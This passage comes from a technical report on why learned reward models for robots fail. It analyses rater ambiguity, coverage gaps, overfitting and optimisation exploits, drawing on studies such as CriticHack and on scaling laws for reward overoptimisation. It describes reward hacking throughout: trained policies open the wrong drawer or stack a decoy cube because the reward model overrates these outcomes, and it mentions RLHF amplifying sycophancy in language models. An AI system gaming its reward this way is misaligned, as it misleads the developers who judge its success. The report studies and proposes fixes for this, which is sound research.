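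Their human votes support this second explanation. One of the researchers judged 300 drawer pairs and called 55 of them ties. The reward model trained on these votes had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97%, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs when the planner searched hard. Accuracy is measured only on pairs with a winner, so the test left out the close ones. When the researchers instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened when they used the true order but left out the 55 ties. Leaving out 55 random pairs didn't cause this failure, so the close pairs evidently contained something the planner needed.

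In a simpler example, a maze, Ward and colleagues extended 200 human votes by rule to 4,115 pairs of similar paths. Reward models trained on the original and extended sets had almost the same test accuracy (89.6% and 89.3%). But after 15 minutes of training, one policy finished at 0.93 of the maximum distance from the goal and the other at 0.50.

### Adapting a robot with few comparisons

Overfitting is a particular danger when engineers adapt a trained robot with few new comparisons. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with robots that could already do a task and used 20 to 400 comparisons to teach them a new style. *FLoRA* shares only its name with the 2026 reward model described earlier. For example, a four-legged Spot robot that followed a person had to learn to stay on one side. A simulated rater made the comparisons.

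After ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the reward model, Spot completed the original task in only 10% of 20 trials. The team's method keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them, adjusting 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536 in a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs. With this method, Spot succeeded in 65% of trials. Another method, which generates extra training data, reached 75%, but Spot had near-collisions in 40% of trials, compared with 10% under the team's method.

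Marta and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to overfitting, and some of their results support this. More data of the same kind should help an overfitted model, and in a simulated button-pressing task, doubling the new comparisons from 200 to 400 raised the fine-tuned robot's return on the original task from 210 to 1,290. But for a simulated walker, doubling the comparisons from 50 to 100 made almost no difference to the return (328 and 333).

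Coverage is also a problem, because comparisons about which side to walk on need not show a robot losing track of the person. A reward model could therefore predict the new style votes perfectly while losing what it had learned about the original task. Adding the original training data back helped considerably in the button task, with a return of 1,035 after 200 new comparisons, which fits this explanation. To measure how much of the damage was overfitting, engineers could test the fine-tuned model on style comparisons it wasn't trained on and on comparisons about the original task. A drop in accuracy on the style comparisons would indicate overfitting, and a drop only on the original task would mean that the new data hadn't covered it.

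### A policy that has memorised its scenes

A policy can overfit even if its reward is correct. A robot that trains on 20 arrangements of cups might learn 20 separate sequences of movements and fail on a new arrangement. To check for this, engineers freeze the reward model and compare the policy's actual task outcomes in its training scenes with those in new scenes generated the same way. If they then retrain the policy on more scenes, any improvement must come from the added scenes, because the reward model hasn't changed.

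The coin-collecting agent described earlier would pass this test despite having learned the wrong goal, because new levels made in the same way as the training levels would still have the coin at the right-hand end.

If a policy succeeds in 90% of 50 training scenes but only 70% of 50 new ones, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. Fifty attempts at the same five scenes would be much weaker evidence. The new scenes also should not be used to choose the policy's settings, because they would then no longer count as new.

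If performance drops in new scenes, either the policy or the reward model may have overfitted to the training scenes. Cross-scoring in the new scenes can show which, as it can when a policy has learned the wrong goal. If the reward model still scores successes there above failures, the policy has probably memorised its training scenes and needs to train in more scenes rather than on more comparisons. This is an inference from how the training works.

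### A reward that works for only one policy

When a reward model and a policy train together, the reward model only has to be accurate for the policy's current behaviour. It can guide the policy from one stage to the next and still end up describing the task poorly. Engineers check for this with the retraining test, in which they freeze the finished reward model, train a new policy on it from a random start, and measure the true outcome.

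In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

A larger budget made the original policies better but the retrained ones worse, so anyone who looked only at the original policies would have concluded that the reward model was improving.

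The likely reason is that too few of the clips showed bad running. The comparisons came in 50 rounds of 40. With a budget of 8 million steps, the policy trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, compared with 20,000 at the smallest budget. It soon ran well, so most of the later clips showed good running. In an example from the smallest budget, the clips were spread much more evenly from bad to good. A new policy starts by flailing about, and a reward model trained on few clips of flailing may not be able to guide it towards running.

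McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model "effectively over-fit" to high-reward behaviour. The problem they describe is closer to a coverage gap, because fresh clips from the same mixture would also show mostly good running, and the reward model might rank them very accurately. Only a drop in accuracy on those clips would be evidence of overfitting in the narrower sense.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. In a small grid world, a larger budget did not make retraining noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues think this may be because the original policy there either finds the best route or fails completely, with little in between.

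Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a hand-written reward function can also be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings. The first retraining should therefore use the original algorithm. If it succeeds and a run with a different algorithm fails, the reward may still describe the task correctly but be hard for the second algorithm to learn from. A ground-truth control with each algorithm would help check this.

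If engineers only want the policy they already have, and it works, they may not care that the reward model can't train another policy. This limitation matters if they plan to reuse the reward model for a new robot or with a better optimiser.

### What an ensemble can and cannot fix

McKinney and colleagues also tested an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are averaged. They used a grid of 400 cells. A wall with a narrow gap divided the grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earned rewards for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so there were few examples from outside.

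With a single reward model, some retrained policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With an ensemble of five, every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. This held across 20 seeds, and the ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies.

Averaging helps because each network makes different errors where data are scarce. Suppose the policy will move to a cell in such a region if the cell is overrated by at least 10 points, and one network's errors there have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors in 200 such cells are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one cell is overrated by that much. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8 and the chance to roughly two in a million.

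An improvement from an ensemble therefore suggests that the networks make different errors. It doesn't show whether overfitting or a coverage gap caused them, since either can make errors differ between networks.

Real networks trained on the same votes also share many of their errors. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, disagreement among five reward models understated the true spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting one standard deviation of disagreement from the average score raised the true return on the drawer task from 504 to 801 when the planner searched hard. On a plate-sliding task, the return was 436 with a single model and 406 with the ensemble and this penalty, a difference well within the margin of error.

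## When has the optimiser exploited the reward?

The errors described so far are present in a reward model before any policy trains on it. An optimisation exploit also requires a behaviour that the reward model overrates to become more frequent during training. If a robot opens the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts both before and after training, that fault is not an exploit because its frequency hasn't increased.

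The best-known sign of an exploit is that the learned reward keeps rising while true performance falls. But a robot can also get better at its task and exploit the reward in the same training run, and the exploit is then much easier to miss.

### The classical sign

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the classic pattern of reward exploitation in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which served as the true score, rose at first and then fell.

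One of their two optimisers was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true score was close to

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the gain peaked at 10 answers, for example, it would be gone at about 740.

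Reinforcement learning, the other optimiser, followed a different curve and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisers. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the true score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence.

More comparisons raise the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only about 40%. Their experiments were also on language models, and nobody seems to have fitted the same law to robots.

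The pattern does occur in robots. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model's judgements of success as the reward. The learned reward rose during training, but the arm never succeeded with any of the five seeds. The vision-language model often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

Bakshi and Bose varied how hard their planner searched for high scores. With a reward model trained on crowd-sourced votes, harder search cut a running robot's true return from 480 to 262, but with the true reward it raised the return from 884 to 980. For a one-legged hopping robot, the return fell from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but it also fell from 575 to 396 with the true one. The reward model therefore can't be blamed for all of the hopper's decline, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and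 could choose plans that led to a fall later.

### An exploit that grows alongside success

In *CriticHack*'s drawer task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The researchers read both distances from the simulator, but the reward models received only camera images and the instruction.

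The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. On the 512 evaluation seeds, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of it on different rewards, with these changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that pulled the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
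| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have approved all four rewards. The figures in the last column are larger than those in the third because they include attempts in which the arm opened both drawers, which count as successes.

In a second drawer study, which started from a different policy, the arm mostly went from achieving very little to opening one drawer or the other. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed for reasons other than the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, while 50 attempts changed in the opposite direction.

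The researchers also tested seven of the first study's policies on a physical Franka arm, without any further training. Each condition had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. This shows that behaviour learned in simulation carried over to a real cabinet, but we can't tell from it what would happen if the training took place on the physical arm.

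Liang and colleagues found some evidence of reward exploitation when they trained a physical robot arm with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score to an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. Because the system used these scores to detect success, it ended those attempts early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. The arm's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% for Robometer.

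*CriticHack* found the same kind of error in Robometer. The published recipe subtracts one point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the success probability passes 0.6. In recorded drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it did so earlier in the failures (step 236 on average, compared with step 295). An attempt that ends earlier loses fewer points, so opening the wrong drawer could receive a higher reward than opening the right one.

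### Did optimisation cause the growth?

The arm sometimes opened the wrong drawer before training, so finding this failure afterwards is only weak evidence that the optimiser exploited the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same issue for models that work with images and text. Either training failed to correct a fault the starting model already had, or it made the fault worse.

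The ground-truth control is evidence that wrong-object failures didn't rise above the starting policy's level merely because any successful training makes the arm pull harder on whatever handle it reaches. Training on true completion raised success by more than training on the learned reward did, yet left wrong-object failures nearly unchanged. The two trained policies also ended up about equally far from the starting policy, with KL divergences of 2.46 and 2.33 per decision, so a smaller change in the control doesn't explain the difference.

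The difference was also consistent across training seeds. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. Of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, only two would separate the results this completely, which gives $p = 0.008$. The researchers later repeated the experiment with three more runs per reward, and the two groups still didn't overlap.

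If the learned reward drives the growth, more optimisation should produce more of it. The second drawer study measured this at four points during training. It also included a corrected reward, which multiplied Robometer's score by that of a small classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels:

| Training iteration | KL divergence with Robometer | Success with Robometer | Wrong-object failures with Robometer | Wrong-object failures with corrected reward |
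|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | −0.6 |

Each step is small, and the final 3.8 has a margin of error of 3 points. But the rise is steady, and it does not appear with the corrected reward, even though those policies moved slightly further from where they started.

Best-of-$n$ selection allows a cleaner test of optimisation strength, because the policy doesn't change. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short action sequences at each decision. A simulator scored the sequences for progress and safety. It had deliberate errors, such as 10 cm of noise in object positions.

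One analysis reused the same saved decisions and accepted only actions that this simulator predicted to be safe. The highest-scoring accepted action was actually unsafe 95 times when chosen from the first five candidates, and 161 times when chosen from all 75. Part of the increase may have come from 268 decisions where none of the first five candidates was predicted to be safe, so the rule chose nothing from those five and could not choose an unsafe action.

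The overall results would not have caused much concern. Across 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator as the control, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. Most of the harm was therefore improvement that did not happen, which can't be seen without the control.

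### Why the wrong outcome grows

The KL-penalised objective from the start of the report explains how success and a failure can grow together. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the starting policy, $r(x)$ the learned reward for a whole attempt $x$, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The optimiser maximises

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Now define a candidate policy

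$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\tau\log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is called an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

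To find what happens to a type of outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, add up the probabilities of all attempts of that type:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) = p_{\text{old}}(c)\cdot\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\tau} \text{ over attempts of type } c}{\text{average of } e^{r/\tau} \text{ over all attempts}}$$

Under weak optimisation $\tau$ is large, so $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1 + r/\tau$. The fraction is then approximately

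$$1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\tau}$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward for outcome $c$ and $\bar r$ is the mean over all attempts. An outcome therefore grows if it scores above average. It doesn't have to score above success. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition to explain why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences.

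In the first drawer study, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the mean over all attempts was 0.32. With $\tau = 1$, the approximation multiplies the share of wrong-object failures by 1 + 0.61 − 0.32 = 1.29, raising it from 14.1% to about 18% of attempts. Successes rise from 17.2% to about 23%, and the other failures, which scored about 0.18 on average, fall from 69% to 59%. Although Robometer ranked the two drawers in the right order on average, both outcomes still became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little.

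### Where the approximation stops

Average scores matter less as optimisation gets stronger, because $e^{r/\tau}$ gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Suppose 5% of failures of a certain type score 1 and the rest score 0, while all other attempts score 0.3. The failures' mean score is only 0.05, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. At $\tau = 0.1$, however, their average weight is about 1,100, compared with 20 for other attempts. If they began as 1% of attempts, they would rise to 36%.

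*CriticHack* produced the classical sign in this way on a drawer task, again with Robometer as the reward. The researchers froze the policy from the second study and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest in a large set from that study, 13 were wrong-object failures. Two selectors learned to favour the highest-scoring inputs. With the first, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. With the second, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64 and successes fell from 10 to 4.

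The tilt formula suits these selectors well because they can only choose among existing behaviours. Its predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run.

The formula is less exact when training adjusts the whole policy, which can learn movements that the starting policy never made. For the first drawer study, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, compared with a measured rise of 10.2 points over all eight runs. For a policy trained on the outcome classifier alone, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 16 points. The formula seems to predict the direction of a change well but its size poorly.

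### When an outcome has only one competitor

Comparing an outcome with the average of all attempts assumes that the outcome can replace any of those attempts. This was false in *CriticHack*'s second task, in which the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits beside it. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target.

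Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the second of the two positions. When the near-red decoy was there, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% of attempts to 69%, while training on the true outcome eliminated them.

The researchers then swapped the cubes. Decoy stacks now scored 0.52 on average, well above the 0.34 for all attempts but below the 0.73 for target stacks. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, as expected from their lower score than target stacks. Comparing them with all attempts would have wrongly suggested that they would become more common.

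Anyone using the rule therefore has to know which behaviours the policy trades off against each other. In this task, swapping the cubes before training was enough to find out. Finding out could be much harder for a robot with a dozen ways to fail. A person who chose the comparison after seeing the results could also make the rule fit almost anything.

### Why an accurate reward model can have this fault

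Researchers often check a reward model with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

Robometer's AUROC on the first drawer study's starting policy was 0.850, which looks good. There were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so each success has 424 failures to beat. Only 17% of those are wrong-object failures. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of pair:

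$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.092 + 0.759 \approx 0.850$$

Robometer was excellent at telling successes from attempts that achieved little, but only slightly better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall score would still have been 0.76.

This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that more accurate reward models lead to better policies, because they measured task success, which also rose in the drawer studies.

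Reporting the two figures separately helps, but even the 0.539 doesn't predict the growth of wrong-object failures by itself, because the tilt rule depends on how they score compared with all the attempts they could replace. Across the drawer selectors trained on Robometer, their growth had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their mean score and the overall mean, but only 0.10 with the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures. These correlations are rough because there were only five runs.

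The researchers traced the error by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the drawer videos scored close to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher (0.75) than videos of the top one opening (0.60). Robometer's score evidently depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. The researchers recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. If they are right, a coverage gap caused this exploit.

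### A check before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training begins. They collect one batch of attempts, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with, the rule predicts that training will make them more common. This took 120 to 512 attempts in *CriticHack*, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label videos of the attempts.

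The researchers report nine predictions. An asterisk marks the two that they made after training:

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competitors | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
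| Second drawer study, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
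| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% |

All nine were correct. The 2-point rise with the re-rendered drawer reward matched the rise in the ground-truth control. Coin flips would get all seven advance predictions right less than 1% of the time, but the studies share policies and reward models, so they are not seven independent tests.

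The size of the gap on a reward model's own scale is a poor guide to how much failures will grow, so a small gap is not reassuring. Robometer's recipe had a gap of only 0.07 but led to about as many new wrong-object failures as Robometer's success probability, which had a gap of 0.29. This is probably because the optimiser rescales the training signal at every iteration.

### Changing the reward

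Weaker optimisation can help if a few extreme scores are causing the trouble. Khattar and colleagues tried choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. With one type of simulator error, this raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. In the second drawer study, however, wrong-object failures and successes were both already increasing at the first checkpoint, so stopping sooner would have reduced both.

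The safest method that Bakshi and Bose tested limits the search according to the reward model's measured error on the planner's own proposals. On two tasks, it kept 86% to 94% of the return of the policy the planner started from. This avoids a large loss, but the robot would have done better without the search.

*CriticHack*'s main repair, the re-rendered reward, changes the reward model's input images and needs no outcome labels. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position, renders the images again, and gives them to the same reward model. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it started, so the arm gets no credit for moving it.

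On the drawer task, training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had led to 69% decoy stacks, the re-rendered reward led to none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

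Two controls help explain why it worked. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, the wrong outcomes still grew, so the second rendering wasn't responsible for the improvement. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This rule was far too strict, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

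The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit each scene. It also assumes that the task never requires moving unnamed objects. If a robot has to push a box aside to reach a cup, putting the box back could hide the cup or leave the arm overlapping the box. This is a prediction from how the method works, since neither task required the arm to move an obstacle.

### Failures that nobody has named

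*CriticHack* trained whole policies on only two simulated tasks, both with an obvious wrong object. Even there, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the selector experiments' 29 combinations of training run and decoy colour, and in none of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older reward model.

The check also depends on someone naming the failure in advance. If the researchers had sorted attempts only into successes and failures, the 72 wrong-object failures would have been mixed in with the other 352. The "other failures" group could still contain a different exploit, such as slamming the drawer or blocking the camera, whose high average score nobody calculated.

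The check can miss a rare behaviour even when it is on the list. If none of the starting policy's 512 attempts includes the behaviour, the check has no score to compare, but a training run of 5,040 attempts could still produce it.

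## Which new comparisons would tell the causes apart?

Engineers usually add comparisons to repair a reward model, but they can also add them as an experiment. They train several copies of the failed system, give each copy a different kind of new comparison, and see which copies stop failing. Medical researchers call each version in such a trial an arm. Five arms would cover the four causes:

- Re-rating: several raters judge existing pairs again.
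- Same source: raters judge pairs of new recordings that engineers made in the original way.
- Gap: raters judge pairs that include a kind of behaviour the comparisons lack. A script or a person driving the robot produces this behaviour, not the failed policy.
- Exploit: raters compare true successes with failures that the optimised policy produced and the reward model scored highly.
- No new data: engineers add nothing but repeat the rest of the process.

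In every arm, engineers refit the reward model from scratch, freeze it, and train a new policy from the same starting point with the same settings. The arm with no new data shows how much the results vary by chance. The same-source arm is a second control, because more comparisons of almost any kind might help a little. The gap and exploit arms need to outperform both controls.

### Matching the budgets

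If each arm gets 600 votes, the re-rating arm could collect three new votes on each of 200 old pairs, while the other arms could each collect one vote on each of 600 new pairs. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) found that people took about seven seconds to compare two videos of a walking robot, so 600 votes would take about 70 minutes.

Asking the same number of questions in each arm of the experiment doesn't guarantee the same number of usable votes. When the two robots in that study were almost equally good, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. An arm made up entirely of such pairs would yield only about 240 usable votes from 600 questions. Engineers should therefore match the number of usable votes where they can, and record the "can't decide" answers, which are evidence of rater ambiguity.

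New comparisons can also have too little weight. If the original data contain 52,326 comparisons, 600 more are about 1% of the total. Engineers may need to repeat the new comparisons during fitting, the same number of times in every experimental arm.

Training the policies takes the most resources. Five experimental arms with five training seeds each require 25 policies. At 5,040 episodes per run, the figure in *CriticHack*, that means 126,000 episodes. This is feasible in a simulator but not on most physical robots, where engineers could instead refit all the reward models first, then train policies only for the arm with no new data and the one or two arms whose reward models changed most.

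### What each cause predicts

Engineers should measure the reward model's error separately on three kinds of held-out pairs: pairs from the original source, pairs from the coverage gap, and pairs that compare the failed policy's behaviour with true successes. An overall average would hide where the error changed. They should then measure the retrained policy's true outcomes.

Each cell below gives the predicted change in reward-model error, then in the policy. Each column assumes that only one cause is present. The last column is for an exploit whose underlying error has some other source, such as a mistake in a hand-written part of the reward.

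| Arm | Rater ambiguity | Coverage gap | Overfitting | Optimisation exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rating | Falls on close pairs / improves | Unchanged / unchanged | Falls slightly / improves slightly | Unchanged / unchanged |
| Same source | Falls slightly / improves slightly | Unchanged in the gap / unchanged | Falls on fresh pairs / improves | Unchanged / unchanged |
| Gap | Unchanged / unchanged | Falls in the gap / improves | Falls slightly / improves slightly | Falls only if the gap contains the exploit / improves only then |
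| Exploit | Unchanged / unchanged | Falls where the failed policy went / improves if that covers the gap | Falls slightly / improves slightly | Falls on that failure / improves unless another exploit appears |
| No new data | Unchanged / unchanged | Unchanged / unchanged | Unchanged / unchanged | Unchanged / unchanged |

All of these predictions are inferences from the mechanisms. Nobody seems to have run the five arms together on one robot.

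The rater ambiguity column is based on how extra votes affect a near-tie. If two clips are equally good, the true split is 50:50, but a single vote makes it look like 100:0, which is 50 percentage points off. With five votes, the observed split is off by about 19 points on average, so training pushes the reward model less towards giving the clips very different scores. Testing for conflicting criteria or poor camera views requires an extra version of the re-rating arm, with a clearer question for the first or another view for the second.

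The feeding robot illustrates the coverage gap. Let $d$ be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, positive in front of it, in units of 10 cm, and consider clips that last a single moment. The candidate rewards $-d$ and $-|d|$ predict the same votes for every pair in front of the mouth, so neither re-rating those pairs nor adding similar ones can tell the two rewards apart.

The next comparison is between a spoon at the mouth and one 20 cm behind it. Under $-|d|$ the scores are 0 and −2, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the mouth an 88% chance of winning. Under $-d$ they are 0 and 2, and the chance is 12%. One vote for the mouth multiplies the odds in favour of $-|d|$ by $0.88/0.12 \approx 7.4$, and two votes multiply them by about 55.

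The results for Tien and colleagues' reaching arm fit a coverage gap, which more comparisons from the same source should not fix. When they increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, all from the same kind of recording, accuracy on new pairs rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. But the arm's success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and its average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

New recordings should reduce overfitting because chance correlations shrink as the sample grows. An irrelevant feature, such as the cup's starting side, will typically have a correlation of about 0.16 with success in 40 recordings and about 0.08 in 160. Re-rating the original 40 leaves the chance correlation in place, although it may correct some wrong votes that the model had memorised.

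In *CriticHack*'s first drawer study, wrong-object failures became more common even though they scored slightly below successes on average, so adding pairs that teach only that successes rank higher might not stop this exploit. Engineers may also need pairs that compare opening the wrong drawer with doing nothing, in which raters judge opening the wrong drawer to be no better.

### When two causes predict the same result

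Comparisons that include recordings from the failed policy can repair either a coverage gap or an exploit. If the feeding robot puts its spoon behind the patient's head, comparisons that show this should lower the score for that behaviour in both cases.

Checking how often the failure occurred before optimisation helps to separate a coverage gap from an optimisation exploit. If the starting policy often failed this way and the comparisons included many examples, a coverage gap is unlikely. If the failure also became more common during optimisation, the optimiser probably exploited an error in the score that had another cause. If the comparisons included no examples and the failure appeared only during optimisation, both causes probably contributed, because the gap left the behaviour's score undetermined and the optimiser found the behaviour. The gap arm contains none of the failed policy's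 recordings, so it can then test whether better coverage alone would have prevented the failure.

A gap can also do harm without any exploit. If the comparisons lack a good behaviour and the reward model underrates it, the policy will avoid it. The gap arm should help in this case, but the exploit arm shouldn't, because the failed policy never produces the missing behaviour.

If retraining removes the original failure but success hardly rises, a new exploit may have replaced it. Engineers should look at what the robot now does, and can check for a new exploit by cross-scoring the new policy against a good one.

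Rater noise can also make it harder to tell the arms apart. If the same-source arm helps, the extra recordings may have reduced overfitting, or the extra votes may have averaged out careless mistakes. The re-rating arm helps separate these two explanations. Three votes per pair reduce a 10% error rate to about 3%, so if mistakes were the main problem, re-rating should help about as much as new recordings. In a simulator, engineers can also run both arms with error-free votes.

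If no arm helps, the reward model may lack an input the raters had, or be unable to combine its inputs correctly. Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching robot would probably have given this result.

### Building the pairs

A targeted pair should change one feature and keep the others the same. Chen and colleagues built three grid tasks in which the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. Successful agents walk straight to the goal and stop, so calm water predicts success in the recordings. More recordings of this kind can't separate the effect of calm water from the effect of reaching the goal. If the agent instead stops at the goal in one clip and three cells away in the other, the water is calm in both, and only the agent's position can explain which clip the rater prefers.

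Changing exactly one feature is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a paper on language models, uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant attribute, but notes that creating them can accidentally change irrelevant attributes too. It therefore adds pairs in which two answers are shown with an unrelated question and labelled a tie. Since neither answer is relevant, the reward model learns not to reward features such as bullet points for their own sake. A robot version might label two videos of opening drawers a tie for the instruction "pick up the cup", though this is only an analogy.

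The pairs should also include near misses. A reward model could rank every spilled spoonful below every success and still score a spoon that stops 3 cm short of the mouth as highly as a success. Near misses are harder to judge, so raters may need a close-up view or the simulator's measurements.

The reward model could also learn to recognise the policy instead of the failure. If every losing clip in the exploit arm comes from the failed policy, and that policy moves faster than the good one, the reward model could learn to penalise speed. Engineers can reduce this risk by including some of the failed policy's successes and some of the good policy's failures, and by matching the clips' length, lighting and starting scene.

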